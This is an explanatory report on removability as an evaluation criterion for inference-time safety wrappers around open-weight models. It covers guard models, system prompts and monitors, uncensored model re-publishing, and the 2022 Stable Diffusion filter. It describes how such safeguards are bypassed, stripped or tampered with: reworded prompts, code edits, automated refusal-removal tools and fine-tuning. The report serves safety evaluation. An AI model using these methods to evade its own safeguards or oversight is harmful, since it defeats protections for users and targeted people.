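# Removability as an evaluation criterion for inference-time safety wrappers

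## What safety wrappers are and who controls them

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The file does nothing until a program loads it, feeds it text and repeatedly uses the results to choose the next piece of text. That program, or other software running alongside it, can also screen requests, cut off answers or keep records.

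A safety wrapper is any protection that acts while the model runs and sits outside the weights, such as a filter, a monitor, a fixed instruction or a limit on text generation. Protection in the weights themselves is a model-level safeguard. Examples are a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or a gap in the model's knowledge because the developer kept some material out of the training data. Large developers use both kinds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

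### One request, step by step

When someone types a question into a chat service that a company runs on its own servers, the person's computer sends the question and displays the reply. Everything in between happens on the company's machines.

Before the model processes the question, the service's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains standing instructions about the model's task, its tone and the subjects it should decline. It is text stored with the service's software, so the company can rewrite it in a minute without retraining the model.

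An input filter then checks the question. The crudest kind is a list of keywords. A more capable kind is a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its weights are stored in their own file, and the main model runs without them. The company decides what happens when a filter flags a question. *Behold Mythos!* reports that on Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from the AI company Anthropic, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a couple of other subjects, and the service can either refuse the request or pass it on. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes passing the request to a less capable model, which cannot help a malicious user as much.

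If the question gets through, the model starts generating. At each step, it uses the text so far to score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, which has about 201,000 tokens for gpt-oss. The generation code picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A decoding constraint is a rule in that code that blocks or reweights candidate tokens, or throws out whole answers. The weights only produce the scores, so the constraint is part of the wrapper even though it may run inside the same program as the model.

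An output filter checks the model's responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for outputs, reports that most commercial deployments now use guard models to check both inputs and outputs. Checking inputs isn't enough because some requests look harmless in isolation, as when a conversation escalates slowly over many turns or a role-play drifts. If a filter waits for the complete answer, the user may read harmful content before it is flagged, but withholding the answer until the check is done makes the service slower. HaloGuard scores the answer as it streams and stops generation if it detects harmful content.

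*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that judges each output together with the conversation around it, since an attacker can disguise an answer so that it looks innocent alone. The system runs the checks that need more compute only on content that a lighter check has flagged. It also uses probes, small classifiers that work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A probe is more closely tied to one particular model than a keyword list is, but it is still part of the wrapper because the model generates text just as well with the probe switched off.

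The log and whatever monitors it come last. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, for misaligned behaviour (roughly, actions at odds with what the model is supposed to do) whenever outside customers use it with tools. The *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this requires as "significant". A monitor that only reviews records does not stop the answer that triggered it, but it gives the company grounds to ban an account or build a better filter.

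Not all services follow this order, and some skip stages. An evaluator needs to know which stages a service uses, in what order, and who operates each one.

### Hosted access and downloaded weights

On a hosted service, the customer sends text and gets text back, and the provider decides what runs in between. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the release, Anthropic (2026) calls them "two configurations" of that model. A Fable 5 customer who wants Mythos 5 has to ask Anthropic for it.

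An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs a model, for itself or for others. When the weights are downloaded, the deployer chooses which of the stages exist. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said that some developers and businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It titled the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would be building the systems.

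| Part | On a hosted service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals (in the weights) | Sit on the provider's machines | Arrive with the download |
| System prompt | The provider writes it, or limits what customers may write | The deployer writes one, edits it or leaves it blank |
| Input filter | The provider runs it | Exists only if the deployer installs one |
| Decoding constraint | Part of the provider's generation code | Exists only if the deployer's code includes it |
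| Output filter | The provider runs it | Exists only if the deployer installs one |
| Log or monitor | The provider keeps and reviews the records | Any records stay with the deployer |

Deployers who want filters can download the guard models that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer supplies a written policy and some content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers then decide "how, if at all," to use the verdict, and this choice accounts for most of the difference between the table's last two columns. In some of its own launches, OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of total computing on this kind of safety reasoning, and a deployer who wanted to do the same would have to pay for it.

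The same weights can be deployed under both arrangements. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which can safeguard its own hosted service but cannot control copies on other people's hardware. In a middle case, an unrelated company downloads open weights and sells access to them. That company is the deployer, and its customers get whatever wrapper it has installed, though any of them could also download the weights themselves.

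Whether a model has a filter depends on whose copy is meant. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans on users "require control over access to the model", and that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A wrapper's removability therefore depends on the actor. It is how easily, completely and cheaply that actor can run the model without the wrapper.

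### Removal, bypass and tampering

People use "getting around the safeguards" for three different things, and a test of one can say next to nothing about the others.

Removal means running the model without the wrapper. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek puts a wrapper around its R1 model on its official service. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this wrapper, which it calls a risk control system. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a keyword list. If there is a match, the system sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange. A locally run copy of R1 includes none of this, and the paper recommends that developers who build services on R1 set up something similar. A person who downloads the weights and runs them without doing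 so has removed the wrapper, possibly without knowing it existed.

Bypass means getting harmful output past a wrapper that is still running. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a borderline case, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Because Anthropic runs the filter, the new classifier covered every Fable 5 user at once. Anthropic could also withdraw the model, and it did so for more than two weeks that month after the government imposed export controls. Neither step works on downloaded weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that the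 larger gpt-oss model had over 3 million downloads a month from one site, and that no reliable method exists for stopping people from using and sharing their copies.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states so that its trained safeguards fail. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tampered with it to simulate an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a large amount of computing power. Its staff gave the model further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, plus specialised training in biology and cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the level OpenAI labels "High" capability in either field. Outsiders tamper with models too, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) specifically to disable safeguards.

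The 99% figure for Fable 5 is therefore evidence about one bypass. If the weights were public, it would not be evidence about removal, because someone who removes the filter doesn't have to get past it. Removing the filters also leaves the model's training intact, so that person would still have to tamper with the model or persuade it to comply to get past its refusals.

The system prompt fits these definitions less neatly. Its text lies outside the weights, but its effect depends on the model having been trained to obey it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models at the time treated every instruction as though it had full privileges, and proposed training them to defer to the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on such conflicts, teaching it to prioritize system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages.

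Models vary in how well they have learned to put system messages ahead of user messages. In one test, the system message told the model not to output the phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and a user message tried to elicit it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.639, compared with 0.917 for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI concluded that a system message may protect a developer less well on gpt-oss than on o4-mini.

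It is sensible for evaluators to classify the instruction text as a wrapper and the model's habit of following it as a model-level safeguard. A deployer who deletes the text has removed it. A user who persuades the model not to follow the text has bypassed it, and someone who retrains the model to ignore the text has tampered with the model. Deleting the text leaves the habit intact, which is a concern because the model will then tend to obey whatever the deployer writes in its place.

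### Where wrappers fit among open-weight safeguards

AISI set out a broader scheme for sorting protections in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, posted on 29 August 2025. Model-based strategies build the protection into the model, for example by filtering the training data, fine-tuning meant to resist tampering, or marking the weights so that investigators can trace copies. Scaffolding-based strategies release the model alongside external safeguards, such as content filters and tools that monitor inputs, outputs or the model's written reasoning. AISI also counts watermarks and metadata on generated content as scaffolding-based. Procedural strategies concern how the developer handles a release: documentation, audits with full access to the weights, staged release, checks on customers' identities, pulling a model from distribution, or never publishing the weights.

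Safety wrappers are part of the scaffolding around a model. AISI says such safeguards "can be trivially disabled", though it still sees uses for them. Safeguards built into the model are harder to separate from it, but they can still be easy to damage. According to AISI, a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning within minutes.

### A benefit measured with the wrapper on

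DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its risk control system. The company wrote 1,120 questions covering 28 kinds of harm, half in Chinese and half in English, and had a version of GPT-4o grade the answers. The system reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, drawn from a collection of 2,232. In this test, the system reduced the share of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%.

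The 4.3% figure applies to DeepSeek's own service, while the 85.9% figure applies to someone running R1 at home with no added controls. For each competing model in the comparison, *DeepSeek-R1* could give only one figure, which combines the effects of the model and any external controls.

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model reports that a wrapper cuts harmful answers by 80% in tests. If the model would give 100 harmful answers without the wrapper, a deployer who keeps it would get 20, and a deployer who leaves it out would still get all 100. The tests don't measure how many deployers will leave the wrapper out, or whether those who do are the ones who intend harm. The 80% figure therefore doesn't establish how much the wrapper reduces harmful answers overall once anyone can run the model without it.

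## Working out who could remove the wrapper and who would

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could run it without the wrapper. Most of these people don't intend to harm anyone, and some will keep the wrapper because they want it. An evaluator has to work out whether each group of likely users can remove the wrapper and whether they have a reason to. The answers determine whether tests of bypass or tests of removal matter more for that group.

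### Five kinds of actor

| Actor | Ability to leave the wrapper out | Motive | Who gets hurt | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer who keeps the wrapper but has hostile users | The deployer has it, but the users can only send text | The users want output that the wrapper blocks | People the users target | Bypass |
| Careless deployer | Complete | Speed, cost or convenience | Mostly the deployer's own users | Removal |
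| Person who runs the model alone to do harm | Complete | Wants harmful output | People outside the deployment | Removal, then a jailbreak or tampering if the model still refuses |
| Re-publisher who shares a stripped copy | Complete, often with the skill to tamper as well | Ideology, requests from other users, or money | Anyone the downloaders target | Removal and tampering, on other people's behalf |
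| Company hosting open models for others | Complete | Reputation and legal risk favour keeping a wrapper, while cost and some customers favour dropping it | Customers and the people they target | Bypass if the company keeps the wrapper, removal if it doesn't |

Suppose a shop uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions and filters the answers. The shop could switch the filter off but has good reason not to. A customer who wants something harmful has to get it past the filter, so a bypass test is the right one to run. That test only covers the shop's service, though. If the customer downloads the same model at home, they move to the third row of the table, and the shop's filter no longer affects them.

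Careless deployers have the same powers as the shop and less interest in the filter. Guard models take computing power, can delay answers and block some harmless requests. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared several commercial products and found that stronger security often made a system less useful. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose product was in the comparison, but a vendor of guardrails has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks. A deployer who drops a filter for these reasons isn't trying to produce harmful answers. The people at risk are mainly users who receive such answers without looking for them, plus anyone targeted by the occasional hostile user who finds no filter in place.

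When someone runs a model on their own computer to do harm, they are both the deployer and the hostile user, so the wrapper works only if they choose to install it. Evidence about these people is thin because no developer can see their requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, collects some anecdotes. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit organisation, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that strips out a model's refusals. These cases show that some people have the motive, but not how common it is.

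### Four levels of skill

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published a joint framework that sorts actors by what they can do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe four tiers:

- Ordinary users do not change the weights. They run models with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
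- Skilled developers have the computing power of a single server and use public tools to fine-tune or edit models.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a full model, build agents around it and optimise the whole system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

The tiers mostly track the ability to tamper, but removal often takes no skill, since the filters on a developer's own service don't come with the downloaded model. Someone's tier is therefore of little use in predicting whether they could remove such a wrapper. It is more useful for predicting what they could do next, when the model's trained refusals are still in place.

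The same distinction matters for the second edition of Bengio's review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It lists several ways to defeat the safeguards on open-weight models, including deleting the parts of the code that prevent harmful uses and undoing safety training. It adds that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Lack of skill protects nobody if the deployer has to install the wrapper, because an unskilled person gets the unwrapped model by doing nothing. Lack of incentive is a better reason for optimism. People content with a wrapped model will probably leave a working wrapper alone, and they are also the people least likely to do serious harm without it.

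Tampering also requires less skill than it once did. Removing a model's refusals used to require understanding its internals, but a tool released in late 2025 automates the job. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

A model's size still affects who could remove its wrapper. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise just to run, let alone fine-tune, so they expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An evaluator should therefore judge ability for the particular model. Far more people could remove a wrapper from a model that fits on a laptop than from one that needs a rack of specialised chips. This difference shrinks if a hosting company rents out the large model with no wrapper, since its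 customers then need neither the chips nor the expertise.

### How one skilled person supplies many others

Tse and colleagues put more weight on how the tiers interact than on any single tier. A professional team or well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download and run it. The developer also can't limit access to certain tiers, because a public release reaches all of them at once.

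Re-publishing of this kind is already widespread. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original "uncensored" models posted to the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 compressed versions, mostly repackaged by other people to run on consumer hardware. Both figures are counts of model pages, not distinct sets of weights, and they are approximate because a language model sorted the pages and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

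10a Labs counted models whose makers had altered the refusals trained into the weights, and did not count missing filters. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who downloads one of these models, because they get neither its usual refusals nor whatever filter the original developer ran. An evaluator of a wrapper should assume that both protections can disappear in one download.

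The people who alter the models and the people who spread them are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) had published a single uncensored model. Redistribution was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies from one producer's 192 models.

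This pattern suggests that the framework sets the bar for re-publishing too high, at least for small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries, and many of their producers look more like hobbyists than professional teams. Production also sped up after the automated tool appeared, from about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half.

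Once copies spread, taking down the original has limited effect. One of the three largest redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 compressed versions persist elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, describes takedowns as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The two sources can both be right, because a takedown makes a model harder to find if the platform also removes the copies, but achieves little if a search still turns up the same model from another account. Because a few accounts do most of the copying, acting against redistributors would affect more of the supply than acting against producers.

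Download figures give some idea of demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), using a different method from 10a Labs, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. This total doesn't show how many people used the models or how often. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that automated software and repeated requests inflate download counts, especially for small models. But a company may also download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. The average is a poor guide to a typical model because the most downloaded models raise it, and even the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million.

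Not everyone who downloads an uncensored model intends harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Schwartz told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, said he made it because he objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. People who share that motive would probably strip a model even if its filters made few mistakes.

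Some companies strip or commission models as a business. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including well-known hosted ones. 10a Labs reports that Venice commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, and that hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies. Because Venice sells uncensored models, it has a commercial reason to leave protections out, while a host that sells to banks or schools would have a reason to include them. An evaluator therefore has to ask each host whether a wrapper is present, since knowing that a company hosts the model isn't enough to tell.

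### What a scan of exposed models can show

Direct evidence about how people set up open-weight models is scarce because most setups are private, but some deployers leave theirs open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to look for these open installations. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries. About 13% of hosts appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations, while 36% appeared only once.

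The scan found at least 201 hosts running standardised "uncensored" prompt templates that explicitly remove safety guardrails. There, someone had put instructions that work against the model's training where a protective system prompt would go. This is the closest the scan comes to counting deployers who deliberately removed a protection.

The true number is higher because SentinelLABS could count only prompts visible in a host's responses. The researchers could see system prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). The count also covers standardised templates, so a deployer who wrote similar instructions from scratch might not appear in it. And a host running a model whose refusals have been removed doesn't need an "uncensored" prompt.

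Reuters also reports that the researchers judged that 7.5% of the visible system prompts could enable harmful activity. That is a little under 2% of all the models observed, while the 201 amount to about 0.1% of hosts. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one host often holds several models, and a prompt can set a model up for a harmful task without telling it to drop its guardrails.

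The 0.1% figure does not imply that the other 99.9% of deployers keep their wrappers. The scan recorded signs that some people had removed protections, and the absence of those signs is not evidence that a wrapper is running. The 99.9% would include a host with no system prompt and no filter, as well as a host running a tampered model under an ordinary prompt.

The scan would have missed some wrappers in any case. A deployer can put filters in a separate application that passes requests to Ollama, and a scanner that contacts Ollama directly won't see them. Anyone who finds the open connection can also skip the application and send requests straight to the model. Strangers may then be using the model without the wrapper, even though the deployer never decided to remove it and may believe it protects every conversation.

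It is less clear how often strangers can do this. In an earlier and smaller scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 exposed installations and sent each two simple questions. Only 1,500 responded to at least one, so an installation can be visible on the internet without responding to everyone who queries it.

The number of hosts is also a poor estimate of the number of deployers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for Ollama almost every day for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses in total, but only 16,059 were active on the last day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. One deployer may use several addresses over a year, particularly on rented cloud machines, and would then be counted several times in the total.

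Neither scan covers deployers who keep their models behind a firewall or require a password, and these may well be the more careful ones. Xu and colleagues also checked only Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections), although Censys had found over 25% of installations on other ports. The scans probably miss many business deployments. In a survey that SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, 51% of developers using open models said they ran them in live products. Exposed Ollama hosts may be a poor guide to what those developers do.

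The scan therefore can't provide a retention rate, the share of use within a given group in which the wrapper is still running. To estimate one, an evaluator would need to know which hosts had a wrapper, who was using them and how heavily. SentinelLABS provides good evidence that some deployers turn protections off, and a minimum count for one way of doing it.

### On by default or offered separately

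A wrapper that is on by default runs unless someone turns it off. A developer could do this for an open-weight model by building a filter into the standard code people use to load the model. Deleting the filter might take a minute, but somebody would have to decide to do it. An opt-in wrapper is a separate product that does nothing until a deployer finds it, installs it and connects it to the model.

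Guard models for open-weight systems are often opt-in. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard separately from the gpt-oss models, and Meta also releases Llama Guard separately. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard*, the Llama Guard models are gated on Hugging Face, so a deployer has to get access under Meta's licence. When Reuters asked Meta about the exposed hosts, a spokesperson declined to discuss developers' responsibility for later misuse but pointed to the company's protection tools and its guide to responsible use. The fact that those tools exist does not show that any of the 175,108 hosts used them.

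A guard model can also need a lot of memory relative to the model it protects. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. The most common models in the SentinelLABS scan had 8 to 14 billion, and the next most common groups were smaller. Someone running an 8-billion-parameter model on a home computer might need more than twice the memory to load both models at the same level of compression. Smaller guards exist, including a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, so memory use is a reason to check which guard a developer tested and whether typical deployers could run it.

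Whether a wrapper is on by default matters most for careless deployers. Tse and colleagues expect add-on guard models, though easy to disable, to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated actors. Both benefits require the guard to be running, so a default-on filter would protect the users of a deployer who had never thought about safety, unlike an opt-in one.

The Ollama scans offer indirect evidence that people stick with what they first install. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions older than the fix for each of five security flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded in place. Many of the others had disappeared, so the figures don't measure neglect alone, and people who leave Ollama open to the internet may be unusually careless. Still, the finding suggests that a filter included at installation would often stay on, and that an improved filter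 released six months later would reach few existing copies. Anthropic, by contrast, could apply its new Fable 5 classifier to every user at once.

Even people who mean no harm override defaults. Ollama's standard installation accepts connections only from the same computer, and tutorials routinely include instructions for changing that setting so users can connect from another device. The official package for Docker, a widely used system for running software in containers, opens the connection more widely as part of its usual instructions. People could likewise disable a default-on filter if it interfered with something they wanted to do and a tutorial offered a one-line fix.

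An evaluator of an opt-in guard most needs to know how many deployers install it. Download counts don't measure this, because they include automated requests and don't show whether the guard was ever connected to a model. The *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (Cybersecurity Insiders, 2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, provides a rough proxy. In its survey, 23% of organisations said they enforced AI security "inline, at the point of action". That figure covers AI security in general, not guard models or open-weight models specifically. It is also self-reported and leaves out hobbyists and people acting alone.

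A developer who wants credit for an opt-in guard could collect better data by asking a sample of deployers whether the guard is running and how much traffic it checks. Traffic matters because a single hosting company can serve more people than thousands of laptops running the model. The survey would mostly reach deployers willing to answer, so the developer shouldn't treat its results as evidence about people who download the model to do harm.

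## Testing what it takes to remove each part

Careless deployers are more likely to keep a wrapper if leaving it out takes effort, and a developer can measure that effort before release. Published work mostly assumes the effort is small. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing how dangerous open-weight models become without their safeguards, excludes input and output controls because malicious users can reach the model directly. Most filters probably are easy to remove, but a wrapper can have several parts, and more deployers will drop a part that takes a minute to remove than one that takes an engineer a day.

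### How to run the test

The tester first lists every protective component, using the developer's documentation and the model's files. Many image generators run on Diffusers, a code library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, a Diffusers model repository contains all the sub-components the model requires, so its file list can serve as a first draft. The tester then adds any protections the code adds at runtime, such as a default system prompt or a watermark.

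One product name can cover several components. NVIDIA's Cosmos video-generation models come with a package called Cosmos Guardrail, for which NVIDIA lists four parts: a guard model derived from Llama Guard, a keyword blocklist, a classifier that checks video frames, and a filter that pixelates faces. Each part needs its own line in the inventory because a deployer might remove the face filter and keep the rest.

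Next, the tester finds out whether each component runs in the weights, in the library that loads them, in a separate program on the deployer's machine, or on someone else's server. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* similarly sorts safeguards by how much control the developer or provider needs over the deployment environment. One check is to run the system without an internet connection, since any protection that still works is on a machine the deployer controls.

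The tester then runs the system without each component in turn, and finally without any of them. To confirm that a filter is off, the tester resubmits requests it blocked earlier rather than relying on the setting. With an image generator, using the same random seed in both runs produces the same underlying picture, so a filter that acts after generation is the only difference. The tester should also follow the official instructions as a new user would, to see which protections are on, because a documented protection may not be enabled by default.

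The record should include the model version, the software version and the date, since an update can change the result. It helps if the tester didn't build the wrapper, because the person who wrote a filter knows where it is and would remove it faster than a typical deployer.

### Seven measures

- **Skill**, from 0 to 4. At 0 there is nothing to do, because the part is absent unless the deployer adds it. At 1 the person changes a setting or some text, at 2 they edit and debug code, and at 3 they need expertise in machine learning. At 4 they would have to break into someone else's computer systems.
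- **Time**, in minutes of work between having a running system and getting it to run without the part.
- **Money**, in dollars, on top of the ordinary cost of running the model. The figure is negative if removal saves money.
- **Completeness**, as the percentage of blocked behaviour that returns.
- **Loss of useful function**, in percentage points on a set of harmless tasks. The figure is negative if the system becomes more useful.
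- **Detectability**, from 0 to 2. At 0 nobody else can tell. At 1 an outsider could find out by querying the system or examining its output, and at 2 somebody else learns of the removal automatically.
- **Reuse**, from 0 to 2. At 0 each person has to work out the removal for themselves. At 1 they can follow published instructions, and at 2 they can get a copy that already lacks the part.

Completeness takes some arithmetic:

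completeness = (harmful outputs without the part − harmful outputs with the full wrapper) ÷ (harmful outputs with no wrapper − harmful outputs with the full wrapper)

Suppose a model produces harmful output on 200 test requests with no wrapper and on 20 with the full wrapper, so the wrapper blocks 180. When the tester removes only the input filter, the number rises to 65. Harmful output has returned on 45 of the 180 requests, so completeness is 25%. The output filter still blocks the other 135. Removing the output filter alone might bring back 10%, and removing both would bring back 100%. A low score for one part can therefore mean that another part blocks many of the same requests, not that the part is hard to remove. Requests that the model refuses by itself aren't counted, because they produce no harmful output with or without the wrapper.

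Adding the seven scores into a total would be a mistake, because a high reuse score can cancel out a high skill score. If removal takes a machine-learning expert but the expert can publish the result, everyone else only needs to know how to download it. This is how a few producers and redistributors came to supply so many people with uncensored language models.

### The Stable Diffusion filter of 2022

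Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, for public download in August 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes a safety classifier "included by default in the overall software package" and says that users can readily adjust its parameters. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier release to researchers had no such filter until three days before the public release.

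Because the filter came with little explanation, Rando and colleagues worked out its design from the public code. After the model generates an image, the software passes it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent their content. CLIP is trained to give an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and 17 fixed embeddings, each made from a word or phrase for something the filter should block. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the image's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image.

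Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts, all of which turned out to refer to children. If the image is close to one of these, the filter becomes stricter about the other 17. The code that Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces shows by how much. The filter blocks an image if, for any of the 17 concepts,

similarity − threshold + adjustment > 0

The adjustment is 0 unless the image matches a special care concept, which raises it to 0.01. An image that falls 0.005 short of a threshold would therefore normally get through, but the filter would block it if it also seemed to show a child.

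Stable Diffusion's developers published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for a long list of candidate words and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, and the researchers found that it let through violent images, including images of violence against children. Rewording a prompt could also get sexual images past it.

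*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a later study by other researchers, reports that this narrow filter flagged only 40% of the images that people had judged unsafe. The images came from a red-teaming exercise, in which people look for a system's failures, so the filter would probably do better on ordinary requests. The result still matters for completeness, because removing the filter restores everything it blocked, but violent images were available all along.

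The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a Hugging Face discussion of a change that added a description of the filter to the model's documentation, gives a different reason, which was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Secrecy could at best slow down a bypass. It did nothing to prevent removal, because people can leave a filter out without knowing what it looks for. It did hinder honest developers, who couldn't tell that they needed something else to catch violence.

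Removing the filter was easy from the start and soon became easier. Boykis writes that people with enough graphics memory could download a version of the model with no filter, while the version in the Diffusers library had one. Some Diffusers users removed the filter by editing the library's code. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, then reported that version 0.5.1 of the library offered a simpler way to load the model without it. The post recommended this only for experiments and research, and warned that using it in a public service might breach the model's licence. Hugging Face's documentation lists the filter as a separate component, alongside a setting for whether the system requires one.

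That update lowered the skill needed to remove the filter from 2 to 1 on the skill scale and cut the time to about a minute. Removal still cost no money. The weights, the filter's design and its block rate did not change, so a developer who reported only the block rate would have missed that the filter had become easier to remove.

The default changed soon afterwards. In November 2022, patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, changed the Stable Diffusion 2 repository so that people loading the model no longer saw a warning about the filter. A Hugging Face forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, suggests that the next version came with the filter off. One explanation is that the developer had moved the protection into training. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes removing unsafe images from the training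 data of the versions that the company developed alone. Rando and colleagues had recommended this, arguing that it would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

### Image models released in 2025 and 2026

Some newer image models still come with a filter, but it is often a separate package or a licence condition. FLUX.2 dev, a 32-billion-parameter model that the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, shows why an inventory shouldn't rely on documentation alone. According to the model card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* reproduces, the repository includes filters for sexual content and for images that infringe intellectual property, at both input and output. Yet the December 2025 file list for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* shows a text encoder, a tokenizer, the main network, an image decoder and a scheduler, but no filter. The filters are probably in the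 developer's separate code repository, which the card also refers to. The card's example for loading the model through Diffusers doesn't load a filter.

The licence for FLUX.2 dev requires deployers to use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs may check known deployers at random, which gives it some chance of detecting that a business has removed these safeguards. It can also learn about some private users, because the official page requires people to share their contact information and accept the licence before downloading. But Unsloth hosts an identical copy that people can download without doing either, though the licence still applies.

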